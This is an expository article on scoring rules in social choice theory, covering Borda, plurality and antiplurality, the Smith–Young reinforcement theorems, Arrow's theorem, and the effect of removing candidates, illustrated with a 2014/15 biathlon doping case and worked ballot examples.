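# Independence axioms and the geometric family of scoring rules: Borda, plurality and antiplurality

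## What a scoring rule is and how many choices it leaves open

A scoring rule combines several rankings of the same candidates into one. It gives each position in a ranking a fixed number of points, adds up each candidate's points, and ranks the candidates from highest total to lowest. Sports federations use scoring rules to turn a season of races into one championship table. Song contests and prize juries use them too, and a few countries elect members of parliament this way. Scoring rules are part of social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' opinions into joint decisions.

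Scoring rules are easy to run, but choosing one is hard because anyone can write down a list of points, and different lists can produce different winners from the same rankings. Kondratev, Ianovski and Nesterov (2019), in *How Should We Score Athletes and Candidates*, showed that two mild conditions about removing a candidate leave only one number to choose, which sets the ratio between each difference in points and the next.

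### One election, three winners

A ballot is one voter's ranking of all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. (A race result works as a ballot too, with the race in the role of the voter.) The profile is the list of all the ballots. Here is a profile of five ballots over four candidates:

| Number of ballots | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | A, C, D, B |
| 2 | B, C, D, A |

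Three scoring rules come up often in the literature. Plurality has the points (1, 0, 0, 0), so it counts first places. The Borda count has (3, 2, 1, 0), so a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it on a ballot. Antiplurality, also known as the veto rule, has (1, 1, 1, 0), so a candidate's total is the number of ballots that do not rank it last. The next table shows how many ballots put each candidate in each position, followed by its total under each rule.

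| Candidate | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Plurality | Borda | Antiplurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

On the same ballots, A wins under plurality, B under Borda and C under antiplurality. Three voters rank A first and two rank A last, while no voter ranks C first or last. The ballots alone do not settle which kind of support ought to win.

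A scoring rule uses only the position counts from the ballots. Anderson, Camara and Pike (2019, *Positional Voting and Doubly Stochastic Matrices*) treat the counts as a square matrix and the points as a column of numbers, so that the election result is the product of the two. Two profiles with the same counts therefore give the same result under every scoring rule, even if the individual ballots differ.

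### Why only the gaps matter

A gap is the difference in points between one position and the next one down. With four candidates, the Borda gaps are 1, 1, 1, the plurality gaps are 1, 0, 0, and the antiplurality gaps are 0, 0, 1. By the usual convention, no gap is negative and at least one is positive.

If last place is worth nothing, there is a second way to add up a candidate's total. Multiply the first gap by the number of ballots with the candidate in first place, the second gap by the number with it in the top two, the third by the number with it in the top three, and sum. For A those counts are 3, 3, 3; for B they are 2, 4, 4; for C they are 0, 3, 5. Writing g₁, g₂ and g₃ for the gaps, A's lead over B is

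(3 − 2)g₁ + (3 − 4)g₂ + (3 − 4)g₃ = g₁ − g₂ − g₃.

So the order of A, B and C depends only on the gaps between the points for successive places. A finishes ahead of B exactly when the gap between first and second place is bigger than the other two gaps together. B finishes ahead of C when 2g₁ + g₂ is bigger than g₃, and A finishes ahead of C when 3g₁ is bigger than 2g₃.

This is why many lists that look different are the same rule. Two lists are linearly equivalent when one becomes the other by multiplying every entry by a positive number α and then adding a constant β. Every candidate appears once on each ballot, so with n ballots a total of T becomes αT + nβ. Because α is positive and nβ is the same for every candidate, the order doesn't change. The lists 4, 3, 2, 1 and 8, 6, 4, 2 and 5, 4, 3, 2 all give the Borda count.

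Conversely, two lists that are not linearly equivalent give different rankings for some profile. Two lists from sport provide an example. The biathlon World Cup of 2014/15 gave 60, 54 and 48 points for the top three places, and the 125cc motorcycle championship of 1999 gave 25, 20 and 16. The gaps between these scores are 6 and 6 in biathlon but 5 and 4 in the motorcycle championship. Suppose athlete a wins five races with b second each time, and in six further races b comes second and a comes third. Then a leads by 221 to 220 on the motorcycle points, but b leads by 594 to 588 on the biathlon points.

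The same trick works for any two lists that differ in the ratio of some pair of gaps. We pick a fraction strictly between the two ratios, and its numerator and denominator determine how many races of each kind to run. So two lists give different rules exactly when some ratio of gaps differs between them.

Varying the list does not change the result of the five-ballot election much. D always finishes last or tied for last, and the three inequalities above leave only four possible strict orders: A, B, C, D; B, A, C, D; B, C, A, D (with the points 4, 3, 2, 0, for instance); and C, B, A, D.

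Other profiles are much less stable. Anderson and colleagues give one with 38 ballots and four candidates in which the Borda winner comes last under plurality, with 31 second places, seven third places and no first places. They also reprove Donald Saari's theorem that, with k candidates, a single profile can yield up to k! − (k−1)! different strict rankings as the points vary, and that some profiles reach this limit. The limit is 18 of the 24 possible rankings for four candidates, and 3,265,920 of 3,628,800, or 90%, for ten. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show how often real ballots come near it.

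### A separate list for every number of candidates

So far the number of candidates has stayed at four, but in practice it changes. A candidate withdraws, or a doping ruling removes an athlete from results that are years old. The same ballots then need scoring again with three candidates, and a list of four scores no longer fits.

Organisers of sporting events mostly shorten the list by dropping its last number. This works for plurality, which becomes (1, 0, 0), and for Borda, since (3, 2, 1) is linearly equivalent to (2, 1, 0). It fails for antiplurality, because (1, 1, 1, 0) becomes (1, 1, 1) and everyone ties on every profile. Dropping the first number instead works for antiplurality but not for plurality, which becomes (0, 0, 0), and no single way of shortening a list works for every rule.

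Kondratev and colleagues define a scoring rule as a collection of lists, one for each number of candidates k up to some maximum m, and require no connection between the lists. For k candidates, plurality is (1, 0, ..., 0), antiplurality is (1, ..., 1, 0) and Borda is (k−1, k−2, ..., 1, 0). A rule that uses Borda points for three candidates and plurality points for four is peculiar, but it meets this definition. *Computing the Extremal Possible Ranks with Incomplete Preferences* (2020) also starts from one list per number of candidates, but calls a rule "pure" only if each longer list comes from the one before it by inserting a single number somewhere.

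### Lists for breaking ties

Plurality left C and D tied on zero points in the five-ballot election, which is odd given that all five voters put C above D. Antiplurality left A and D tied on three. A generalised scoring rule deals with ties by adding further lists of points. The first list ranks the candidates, and each later list is used only to separate candidates who are still tied. An ordinary scoring rule has only one list. The biathlon World Cup uses two, its main points and then the number of first places, which is plurality.

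Generalised plurality extends plurality in this way. Its first list has a single 1 followed by zeros, its second has two 1s, and so on up to a list with k−1 of them. Candidates who reach the second list already have equal numbers of first places, so comparing their top-two finishes is the same as comparing their second places. The Olympic medal table works the same way, counting gold before silver and silver before bronze. C has three second places and D has none, so C ranks above D and the final order is A, B, C, D.

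Generalised antiplurality, also known as the threshold rule, ranks candidates by fewest last places and breaks ties by fewest second-to-last places. Its first list is (1, ..., 1, 0), its second ends in two zeros, and its third ends in three. A and D tie with two last places each, but D has three second-to-last places and A has none, so the order is C, B, A, D.

Two candidates with identical position counts get identical totals from every list, so they stay tied however many lists are used. In general, no single list gives the same results as the whole sequence. To reproduce generalised plurality on profiles of every size, a single list would have to make one first place outweigh any number of second places.

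### Who uses which points

The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer who described it in a 1781 memoir for the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris. Nicolas Cusanus had proposed a variant in the fifteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Borda was criticizing plurality. In his example, as Weber (2002) presents it in *How many voters are needed for paradoxes?*, five voters rank the candidates A, C, B, four rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, B, A. A wins on first places by 5 to 4 to 3, although seven of the twelve voters put A last. The Borda totals are 10 for A, 11 for B and 15 for C, reversing the plurality order. Weber also finds that, with three candidates, a complete reversal between plurality and Borda needs at least nine ballots.

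Most countries that elect with points use plurality. Slovenia uses Borda points for the two seats reserved for national minorities. Nauru gives 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. Kiribati used a Borda-style count to pick its presidential candidates until 2002. Scoring rules vary far more in sport. Golf's PGA Tour, the Tour de France green jersey and the skiing World Cup all have points lists, and Diamond League sprints in athletics use plain Borda. Formula One went through six lists between 1950 and 2010.

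### Counting the free numbers

A list for k candidates has k entries. By linear equivalence, any list can be rewritten to run from 1 for first place to 0 for last, which leaves k − 2 numbers to choose. With two candidates, the only list is (1, 0). With three, every list reduces to (1, s, 0) with s between 0 and 1, where s = 0 is plurality, s = 1/2 is Borda and s = 1 is antiplurality.

A scoring rule needs a list for every size of field up to m, so the total is

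1 + 2 + ... + (m − 2) = (m − 1)(m − 2)/2.

Writing a separate list of points for each field size leaves 36 free numbers for fields of up to ten, and 171 for fields of up to twenty. Requiring that points never rise further down the ballot restricts the values of these numbers but not how many there are. An organiser who writes one list for the full field and trims it from the bottom has only m − 2 numbers to choose, or eight for a field of ten. Often there is no obvious argument either way for these choices, and the trimming is itself a choice. Tie-breaking lists add more.

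Debating 36 numbers one at a time is impractical, so social choice theorists write down conditions, called axioms, that a good rule should meet, and then work out which rules meet all of them. An axiomatic characterisation is a theorem that identifies exactly which rule, or class of rules, meets a list of conditions. Its proof must show that the rule or class meets the conditions, which is usually the easy part, and that no other rule does.

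The standard first example is Kenneth May's 1952 theorem on choices between two options. May asked for a method that gives a result for every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to changes of mind in the right direction, so that one voter switching sides is enough to break a tie. Majority rule is the only method that meets all four conditions. Other methods qualify if a condition is dropped. For instance, a weighted majority qualifies if voters need not be treated alike, and a two-thirds requirement for changing the status quo qualifies if the options need not be treated alike.

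A characterisation lets people debate a few conditions they can understand instead of a rule's numbers. It does not prove that the conditions are good, and it gives no reason to accept the rule to anyone who rejects one of them. By the 1990s there were so many characterisations of scoring methods that Chebotarev and Shamis needed a table in several parts to list them in *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*. Borda, plurality and antiplurality each have their own characterisations, as does the whole class of generalised scoring rules. John Smith and Peyton Young characterised that class in the 1970s by asking what should happen when two groups of voters who agree combine their ballots.

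## How agreement between groups of voters leads to scoring rules

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values* dealt with a fixed set of voters. In *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, Smith (1973) instead asked for a method that works for an electorate of any size, so that the result for a whole electorate can be compared with the results for its parts. Smith argued that if each of two groups of voters ranks a above b, the two groups together should too. Scoring rules are the only ranking methods that satisfy this condition and three others.

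### Four conditions

For a fixed set of candidates, a ranking method takes a profile with any number of ballots and returns a ranking of the candidates, possibly with ties.

A voting method is anonymous if the result depends only on how many ballots carry each ranking, not on who cast them. A committee that counts the chair's ballot twice breaks anonymity. A method is neutral if renaming the candidates on every ballot renames them in the result and changes nothing else. A Borda count that gives the incumbent an extra half point per ballot breaks neutrality.

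Reinforcement concerns two groups with no voter in common. If one group ranks a above b, and the other ranks a above b or ties them, the combined electorate must rank a above b. If both groups tie a and b, the combined electorate must tie them. This holds wherever either group ranks the other candidates. Smith called this condition separability, and Young called it consistency.

Run-offs break reinforcement. Suppose a method eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, moves those ballots to the voters' next choices, and repeats.

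| Ranking | Group 1 | Group 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In group 1, B is eliminated first and A beats C by 5 to 3. In group 2, C is eliminated first and A beats B by 3 to 2. Both groups therefore rank A above B. But when the groups vote together, C is eliminated first, its three votes go to B, and B beats A by 7 to 6.

Continuity requires that if one group of voters ranks a above b, then enough copies of that group, combined with any second group, will still rank a above b. Generalised plurality, the medal count, breaks this condition because a single ballot can reverse an order on which a million others agree.

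### The theorems of Smith and Young

Smith proved that a ranking method is anonymous, neutral and reinforcing exactly when it is a generalised scoring rule, which can use additional lists of scores to break ties. If the method is also continuous, it needs only one list and is an ordinary scoring rule. Young (1974) gave another proof in *A Note on Preference Aggregation*. In *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, Merlin (2003) considers Young's proof shorter and clearer than Smith's.

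In 1975 Young proved the matching theorem for methods that return only a set of winners. For these methods, reinforcement means that if the two groups' sets of winners overlap, the winners of the combined electorate are exactly the candidates in the overlap. *Voting with Partial Orders* (Endriss and Fioravanti, 2024) restates the result with the same four conditions and lists later theorems that build on it. Most of these keep Young's framework and add one or two conditions that only one rule, such as plurality or antiplurality, can meet.

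Myerson's *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption* derives scoring rules from reinforcement, neutrality and a version of continuity, without assuming that voters submit rankings.

The four conditions do not require points to fall from one position to the next, so they allow the list (0, 0, 1), which rewards last places, and (0, 0, 0), which ties everyone. Smith showed that the points never rise from one position to the next exactly when the rule also satisfies monotonicity, which means roughly that a candidate must not suffer from moving up a ballot. The theorems also apply to only one set of candidates at a time, so an organiser who accepts all four conditions for every field size up to ten still has all 36 free numbers to choose.

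### Where the points come from

Merlin sets out in full Young's proof that a condition about agreement between groups of voters leads to scoring rules. The main steps are easiest to follow with three candidates.

Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, so anonymity reduces any profile to six numbers, the counts of ballots with each ranking. When two groups are combined, their counts are added. Reinforcement implies that copying every ballot the same number of times does not change the result, so only the proportions matter and the rule can be extended to fractional counts.

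Now take two candidates, a and b. For each position, subtract the number of ballots that put b there from the number that put a there. If all these differences are zero, a and b must tie. The reason is that every such profile comes from adding and subtracting multiples of four small ones:

- a, c, b and b, c, a
- c, a, b and c, b, a
- a, b, c and b, c, a and c, a, b
- a, c, b and b, a, c and c, b, a

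Swapping the names a and b in either of the two-ballot profiles gives back the same ballots, so neutrality forces a tie. Renaming a as b, b as c, and c as a likewise leaves the ballots in each three-ballot profile unchanged. If a were ranked above b, then b would have to be above c and c above a, which is impossible in a ranking. So a and b tie here as well, and reinforcement extends the tie to every combination of the four profiles. Therefore, the rule must rank a and b in the same order for any two profiles with the same position differences.

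With k candidates, the order of a and b depends on k numbers, d₁ to d_k, one for each position. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If a comes out above b at two points, reinforcement implies that a comes out above b everywhere on the line between them, because any mixture of the two profiles is a combined electorate. The points where a comes out above b therefore form a convex set, which is a set that contains the line between any two of its points. The points where b comes out above a form a second convex set, the mirror image of the first, and the two do not overlap.

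A flat boundary can always separate two such sets. In a plane it is a line, in ordinary space a plane, and in higher dimensions a hyperplane. Its equation has the form

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + ... + w_k d_k = 0,

and a is above b wherever the left-hand side is positive. But the left-hand side is just a's total minus b's total when position i earns wᵢ points. The weights of the separating hyperplane are the points of a scoring rule. Since renaming can turn the pair a, b into any other pair, neutrality makes the same weights apply to every pair of candidates.

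### What continuity excludes

The argument so far does not cover points on the boundary, where a and b have equal totals. Suppose the method ranks a above b at one of these points. If a small group from b's side of the boundary joins, b comes out ahead however many copies of the original profile there are, because the total stays slightly in b's favour. Continuity rules this out, so a and b must tie everywhere on the boundary.

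Without continuity, the method may split the boundary into a part where a is ahead and a part where b is ahead. Both parts are convex, so a second flat boundary separates them and gives a second list of points. This can repeat, but each round removes a dimension, so there are at most k − 1 lists. Generalised plurality and generalised antiplurality use all k − 1.

If a million voters rank the candidates c, a, b, the medal count puts a above b, since a has a million second places and b has none. Adding one ballot with the ranking b, a, c moves b ahead, because b then has one first place and a still has none. Smith described generalised scoring rules, roughly, as point systems that allow infinitesimal points. The medal count fits this description well, because a second place is worth something, but less than any fraction of a first place.

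The example is a weaker argument against the medal count than it seems, because ordinary plurality, with scores (1, 0, 0), also puts b above a once the last voter joins. Plurality satisfies continuity only because it ignores information that the medal count uses, and so ties a and b among the million voters, all of whom prefer a. Organizers of actual competitions don't seem to mind violating continuity. The biathlon World Cup, for example, violates it by breaking ties on points by number of wins.

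### Agreement on a pair and agreement on a whole ranking

Smith's condition applies whenever two groups agree about a single pair of candidates. A weaker version applies only when two groups produce the same complete ranking, which the combined electorate must then produce too. If a method can return several tied rankings, the combined electorate must return exactly those that both groups returned, provided there are any.

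The run-off in the table above does not violate this version, because group 1 ranks the candidates A, C, B and group 2 ranks them A, B, C, so they do not agree on a whole ranking. This kind of run-off always satisfies this version. If two groups eliminate the candidates in the same order, at every stage the same candidate has the fewest votes in both groups, and therefore in the combined count.

The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible, also passes, and it can disagree sharply with a scoring rule. *Bivariate Scoring Rules* (Lederer, 2024) gives an example with seven ballots, in which three rank the candidates a, b, c, d; two rank them b, c, d, a; and two rank them c, d, a, b. Borda gives 13 points to c, 12 to b and 11 to a. The Kemeny rule ranks these three in the opposite order.

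Lederer's theorem covers both rules. A bivariate scoring rule assigns a number s(i, j) to every position i and every lower position j. These numbers are never negative, and at least one is positive. A ballot with a in position i and b in position j adds s(i, j) to the score of every possible ranking that has a above b, and subtracts it from the score of every ranking that has b above a. The rankings with the highest score win. If s(i, j) is the difference between the points for the two positions, this is an ordinary scoring rule. If s(i, j) is always 1, it is the Kemeny rule. Many other bivariate scoring rules are neither, such as the one where s(i, j) is the cube of the distance between the positions.

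According to the theorem, bivariate scoring rules are exactly the methods that satisfy anonymity, neutrality, continuity, reinforcement for whole rankings, faithfulness, and local agenda consistency. Faithfulness requires that when a single ballot decides between two candidates, the voter's own order is among the results, and that for at least one ballot it is the only result. Local agenda consistency requires that if some candidates are next to each other in a winning ranking, their order there is still a winning one when the same ballots are used to rank only those candidates.

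Extend that last condition from neighbours to any selection of candidates, and only scoring rules remain. The reason is one of the three-ballot profiles from Young's proof. Let three voters put a, b and c in positions i, j and k, in the orders a, b, c and b, c, a and c, a, b. The net score for a over b is

s(i, j) + s(j, k) − s(i, k).

By symmetry, b has the same net score over c, and c over a. If this net score is positive, deciding each pair separately puts a above b, b above c and c above a, which no ranking of all three can match. If it is negative, the cycle is reversed. So the net score must be zero, which means that s(i, k) equals s(i, j) plus s(j, k). This is exactly the condition for s to be a difference of points. The Kemeny rule fails it, because its net score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

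Lederer studies methods that return sets of strict rankings, while Smith's return a single ranking that can include ties, so neither theorem contains the other. They are linked because the extended condition requires a and b to have the same order in the full result as when only those two are ranked. Reinforcement for whole rankings, applied to just a and b, then becomes Smith's condition for a pair. Lederer considers the extended condition too restrictive because it rules out circular results among pairs, and experiments have found that people's own choices are sometimes circular.

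### Should the agreement of two groups bind the whole?

The main objection to reinforcement comes from the tradition of the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and rival. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other in one-to-one majority comparisons. Condorcet thought that such a candidate, when there is one, should be elected.

Suppose six voters split evenly among the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A and C, A, B. Any anonymous and neutral method ties all three candidates. A second group has three voters, two with A, C, B and one with C, A, B. A is the Condorcet winner in this group and also wins under every scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for second. Reinforcement then requires A to win when the two groups are combined. But five of the nine voters prefer C to A, and five prefer C to B, so C is the Condorcet winner in the combined electorate.

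Young and Levenglick (1977) use a construction of this kind in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* to prove that, with three or more candidates, no method that always elects the Condorcet winner can satisfy reinforcement for winners. Anyone who thinks a five-to-four majority should decide between C and A therefore has to reject both reinforcement and scoring rules.

The two sides disagree about whether the first six ballots should affect the winner. Condorcet's side can point out that four of those six voters prefer C to A, and that this preference still counts even though the group as a whole is tied. The other side can answer that four of the six also prefer A to B, and four prefer B to C. Because these preferences form a cycle, the ballots support every candidate equally, and on this view a tied group should not change the winner.

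Kondratev and colleagues defend reinforcement with an example from sport. They would find it very strange if a biathlete came first in every category of the championship (the sprint, the pursuit and so on) but not first overall. They also value the predictable way each new result changes the totals under a scoring rule.

Supporters of Condorcet's principle can instead require only that if two groups of voters produce the same whole ranking, the combined group produces it too. Young and Levenglick show that this weaker requirement is compatible with electing the Condorcet winner, and that together with neutrality and a unanimity condition it leads to the Kemeny rule. However, it still allows a biathlete who wins every category to lose the championship.

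For a championship, that seems too much to accept, because the categories are real and spectators can see who won each one. This objection is weaker for a single election with one count. There the two groups are hypothetical, and the five of the nine voters who prefer C to A might reasonably ask why they should lose because of an imaginary division of the electorate.

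## Why no scoring rule is independent of every other candidate

Kaisa Mäkäräinen of Finland won the women's pursuit title in the 2014/15 biathlon World Cup with 348 points over seven races. Darya Domracheva of Belarus came second with 347, and Ekaterina Glazyrina of Russia came tenth with 190. On 24 April 2018 the International Biathlon Union's Anti-Doping Hearing Panel annulled all of Glazyrina's results from December 2013 to February 2017. In one of the seven races Glazyrina had finished second and Domracheva thirteenth. The annulment moved Domracheva up to twelfth in that race and raised her points for it from 28 to 29.

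Now both had 348, and Domracheva won the tie-break on number of wins, with four to Mäkäräinen's two. In March 2019 BelTA, the Belarusian state news agency, reported that the trophy had gone to Domracheva. The IBU eventually gave it to both athletes, which Kondratev and colleagues call an ad hoc solution. They also warned that the same problem could arise with the overall title for 2013/14 if the IBU removed another biathlete, Olga Zaitseva, from the results, and doubted that two athletes could share such an important trophy. The IBU has since named both Mäkäräinen and Tora Berger of Norway winners of that title, on the principle that clean athletes should not suffer for other people's doping.

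Glazyrina's disqualification did not change how the two pursuit rivals had raced. Mäkäräinen's points stayed the same because she had beaten Glazyrina in all seven races. Domracheva had lost to Glazyrina once, so she moved up from thirteenth to twelfth in that race and gained the one point she needed.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, would prevent this. It requires that the order of a and b in the result depend only on how each ballot orders a and b. For the pursuit title, the order of Mäkäräinen and Domracheva could then depend only on their head-to-head results, in which Mäkäräinen finished ahead in the first two races and Domracheva in the other five. Removing Glazyrina leaves those results unchanged, so it could not change the order of the two.

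Suppose a method ranks at least three candidates, possibly with ties, for every profile, and satisfies unanimity: if every ballot puts a above b, the result does too. Arrow proved that such a method can satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed ballot decides the order of every pair of candidates. In sport, as Kondratev and colleagues point out, this could be a championship where only the final race counts. That isn't absurd, but it gives nobody a reason to watch the earlier races. The same two conditions also lead to dictatorship when the method picks a single winner instead of a full ranking.

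If the method is also anonymous and neutral, three ballots are enough to show the conflict. As in Young's proof, the method must tie all three candidates on the ballots a, b, c and b, c, a and c, a, b. Two of these ballots put a above b and one puts b above a. Independence and anonymity mean that only this count can affect how a and b compare, and neutrality means that the same count must have the same effect on every pair. A two-to-one split therefore always produces a tie.

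Now take three ballots that rank the candidates a, b, c; a, c, b; and b, a, c. Candidates a and b split the ballots two to one, so they tie. So do b and c, and therefore a and c tie as well. But all three ballots put a above c, so unanimity requires a to finish ahead of c. Arrow's theorem goes further, showing that any method that meets the other conditions is a dictatorship, without assuming that the method treats voters or candidates alike.

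### One extra gap

This argument doesn't apply to plurality, which doesn't satisfy unanimity, as its tie between C and D in the five-ballot election showed. A direct example covers all scoring rules. As before, g₁ is the gap between first and second place, and g₂ is the gap between second and third.

| Ballot 1 | Ballot 2 | a's lead over b |
|---|---|---|
| a, c, b | b, a, c | g₂ |
| a, c, b | c, b, a | g₁ |
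| a, b, c | b, c, a | −g₂ |
| c, a, b | b, c, a | −g₁ |

In every row, ballot 1 puts a above b and ballot 2 puts b above a, so independence requires the same result in all four. But at least one gap is positive. If g₂ is positive, a wins the first row and b wins the third. If g₁ is positive, a wins the second row and b wins the fourth. With more candidates, the same three can take any three neighbouring places that include a positive gap.

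The rows differ only in where the ballots rank c. When a ballot ranks c between a and b, two gaps separate a and b instead of one. Deleting c leaves one ballot ranking a over b and the other ranking b over a, which is a tie, so a lead in any row comes entirely from c's position.

### How much the order can change

In the biathlon case two athletes swapped places after finishing one point apart, but much larger changes are possible. One example uses the seven ballots on which Borda and the Kemeny rule disagree: three voters rank the candidates a, b, c, d; two rank them b, c, d, a; and two rank them c, d, a, b. The Borda totals are 13 for c, 12 for b, 11 for a and 6 for d. If d withdraws, the new totals are 8 for a, 7 for b and 6 for c. The order of the other three is reversed, although d was a distant last.

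When d leaves, each remaining candidate loses one Borda point for every ballot that ranked it above d, so a loses 3 points, b loses 5 and c loses 7.

Peter Fishburn showed in *Inverted orders for monotone scoring rules* (1981) that for every scoring rule whose points fall strictly from each position to the next, including Borda, there is a profile in which removing one candidate reverses the order of all the others. So Mäkäräinen could win a biathlon season and then drop to last place because a single other athlete was disqualified.

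This happens even though all seven voters preferred c to d. Kondratev and colleagues note that plurality is the only scoring rule whose result never changes when we remove a candidate whom some other candidate beats on every ballot. Such a candidate has no first places, so removing them does not redistribute any points under plurality.

Saari extended the result from reversals to any reshuffling in *A dictionary for voting paradoxes* (1989). The article *Voting paradoxes* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives a precise version of this kind of theorem. With n candidates there are 2ⁿ − (n + 1) groups of two or more, which makes 11 groups for four candidates and 1,013 for ten. For almost all choices of points, whatever ranking is chosen for each group, some profile produces all of those rankings when the rule scores each group separately. For instance, A can win among four candidates and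 come last in every pair and every trio that includes A.

The Borda count is an exception. A candidate who loses every one-to-one comparison collects less than half of the Borda points available against each rival, so its total is below average and it can't win against the full field. According to the same article, using Borda for every group of candidates minimizes the number and kinds of paradoxes.

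These theorems establish what is possible but not how often it happens. Kondratev and colleagues cite a 1982 result by William Gehrlein and colleagues that, if all rankings are equally likely, Borda is the scoring rule most likely to keep the same winner after a random candidate is removed. Races don't fit that assumption well because some athletes are faster than others.

### Removing only the winner or only the loser

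A weaker requirement protects the ranking only against a few removals that matter in practice. Independence at the top requires that removing the overall winner leave the order of the others unchanged. An organiser who disqualifies a champion could then give the title to the runner-up without recounting, and an employer whose first choice declines could call the next person on the list. Independence at the bottom requires the same when the last-placed candidate is removed, which matters because weak entrants are easy to add to a race or to a benchmark comparison of AI models.

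Lederer's agenda conditions for scoring rules also involve ranking fewer candidates, but they leave every name on the ballots, so all candidates keep their positions. Here the removed candidate's name is deleted from the ballots, and everyone below it moves up, as Domracheva did.

In the seven-ballot example, d came last under Borda and removing it reversed the order of the other three candidates, so Borda is not independent of the last-placed candidate. If all seven ballots are reversed, d wins with 15 points, followed by a, b and c with 10, 9 and 8. Removing d again reverses the order of the other three, so Borda is not independent of the winner either.

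The Kemeny rule satisfies both conditions. It chooses the ranking that agrees with as many of the ballots' pairwise preferences as possible, which is also the ranking with the fewest disagreements. A disagreement is a pair that a ballot puts in the opposite order. On the seven ballots the Kemeny ranking is a, b, c, d, with 14 disagreements out of a possible 42. The Borda order c, b, a, d has 19.

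Removing the winner is harmless because, as long as the winner is in first place, the number of disagreements that involve it is the same however the others are ordered. So the others must already be in the order with the fewest disagreements among themselves, since a better order would lower the sum. The same argument works for removing the candidate in last place.

Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, showed that no other method works if it must also be anonymous, neutral and unanimous and satisfy reinforcement for whole rankings. Unanimity here means that if all ballots are identical, their ranking is the only result. Lederer used the theorem on bivariate scoring rules to derive a variant that replaces unanimity with continuity and faithfulness.

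*The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) studies a small change to the Kemeny rule, which squares each ballot's number of disagreements before adding. The new rule is still anonymous, neutral and unanimous and satisfies reinforcement for whole rankings, so by Young's theorem it must fail independence at the top or the bottom. After squaring, the disagreements that involve the winner can no longer be separated from the rest.

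Young also gives the Kemeny rule a statistical justification, which goes back to Condorcet. Suppose a true ranking exists and each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability, above one half. The Kemeny ranking is then the most likely to be true. Young adds that Borda sometimes gives a sharper estimate when the goal is to find only the best candidate.

The Kemeny rule also has practical drawbacks. Forty athletes have about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible rankings, and finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Kondratev and colleagues add that spectators could not follow the calculation, so the rule would be a black box to them. Lederer (2026), in *Characterizations of Sequential Scoring Rules in Rank Aggregation*, points to an example in which swapping two candidates near the bottom of one voter's ballot almost reverses the Kemeny ranking.

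### Keeping one condition and giving up the other

A method that satisfies only one of the two conditions is easy to build. For independence at the top, the method finds the winner with a scoring rule, ranks that candidate first, removes them from every ballot, scores the shortened ballots to find second place, and continues this way. For independence at the bottom, it ranks the candidate with the lowest total last, removes them and scores again.

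Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022), in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, call these methods sequential-winner and sequential-loser rules. Several sequential-loser rules are old, including instant run-off (plurality points), Coombs' rule (antiplurality points) and Baldwin's rule (Borda points). Boehmer and colleagues knew of no earlier formal study of sequential-winner rules.

Lederer compares some of these methods on the twelve ballots that Weber uses to show that plurality and Borda can give opposite orders. Five voters rank the candidates A, C, B, four rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, B, A. All the methods below follow the majority when two candidates are left, so the result after removing a candidate is easy to check.

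| Method | Result | Others after removing the winner | Others after removing the loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A, B, C | C, B (changed) | B, A (changed) |
| Sequential plurality | A, C, B | C, B (same) | C, A (changed) |
| Instant run-off | B, A, C | C, A (changed) | B, A (same) |
| Kemeny | C, B, A | B, A (same) | C, B (same) |

Plurality, sequential plurality and the instant run-off all count only first places, but they give three different rankings. Borda, antiplurality and the sequential rules based on antiplurality all agree with Kemeny here.

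Suppose a method that is independent at the bottom had put Domracheva and Mäkäräinen in the top two places for the pursuit title. Repeatedly removing the last athlete until only those two remain would not change their order. If the method follows the majority of races when there are two athletes, it must rank Domracheva first, because she finished ahead of Mäkäräinen in five races and behind her in two. Glazyrina could then have affected the title only by letting a third athlete into the top two.

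*On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules* (Freeman, Brill and Conitzer, 2014) shows that, assuming anonymity, neutrality and a form of continuity, sequential-loser rules are exactly the methods that satisfy independence at the bottom and reinforcement for last place. Reinforcement for last place means that if two groups of voters have some last-placed candidates in common, the combined electorate puts exactly those candidates last.

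Independence at the bottom means that the whole ranking is determined by who comes last at each step, as last-placed candidates are removed one at a time. Reinforcement for last place then lets Freeman and colleagues apply Young's theorem, which is about winners, to losers, so some list of points must decide who comes last. Boehmer and colleagues reverse the ballots to get the matching theorem for sequential-winner rules.

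Neither theorem links the lists for different numbers of candidates, so both leave an organiser with as many free numbers as Smith's theorem did.

Lederer sees no reason to want reinforcement specifically for last place. Someone who finds it natural there will probably also want it for every pair of candidates. That is Smith's condition, which again yields scoring rules.

Sequential-loser rules also have a defect that seems serious for sport. Freeman and colleagues cite Smith's proof that none of them is monotone, so a candidate can lose by doing better. Suppose six voters rank the candidates A, B, C, five rank them C, A, B, four rank them B, C, A, and two rank them B, A, C. The instant run-off eliminates C, and A beats B by 11 to 6. If the last two voters move A up to first place, B has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and C beats A by 9 to 8. Under sequential-winner rules, a candidate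 can similarly climb out of last place by doing worse.

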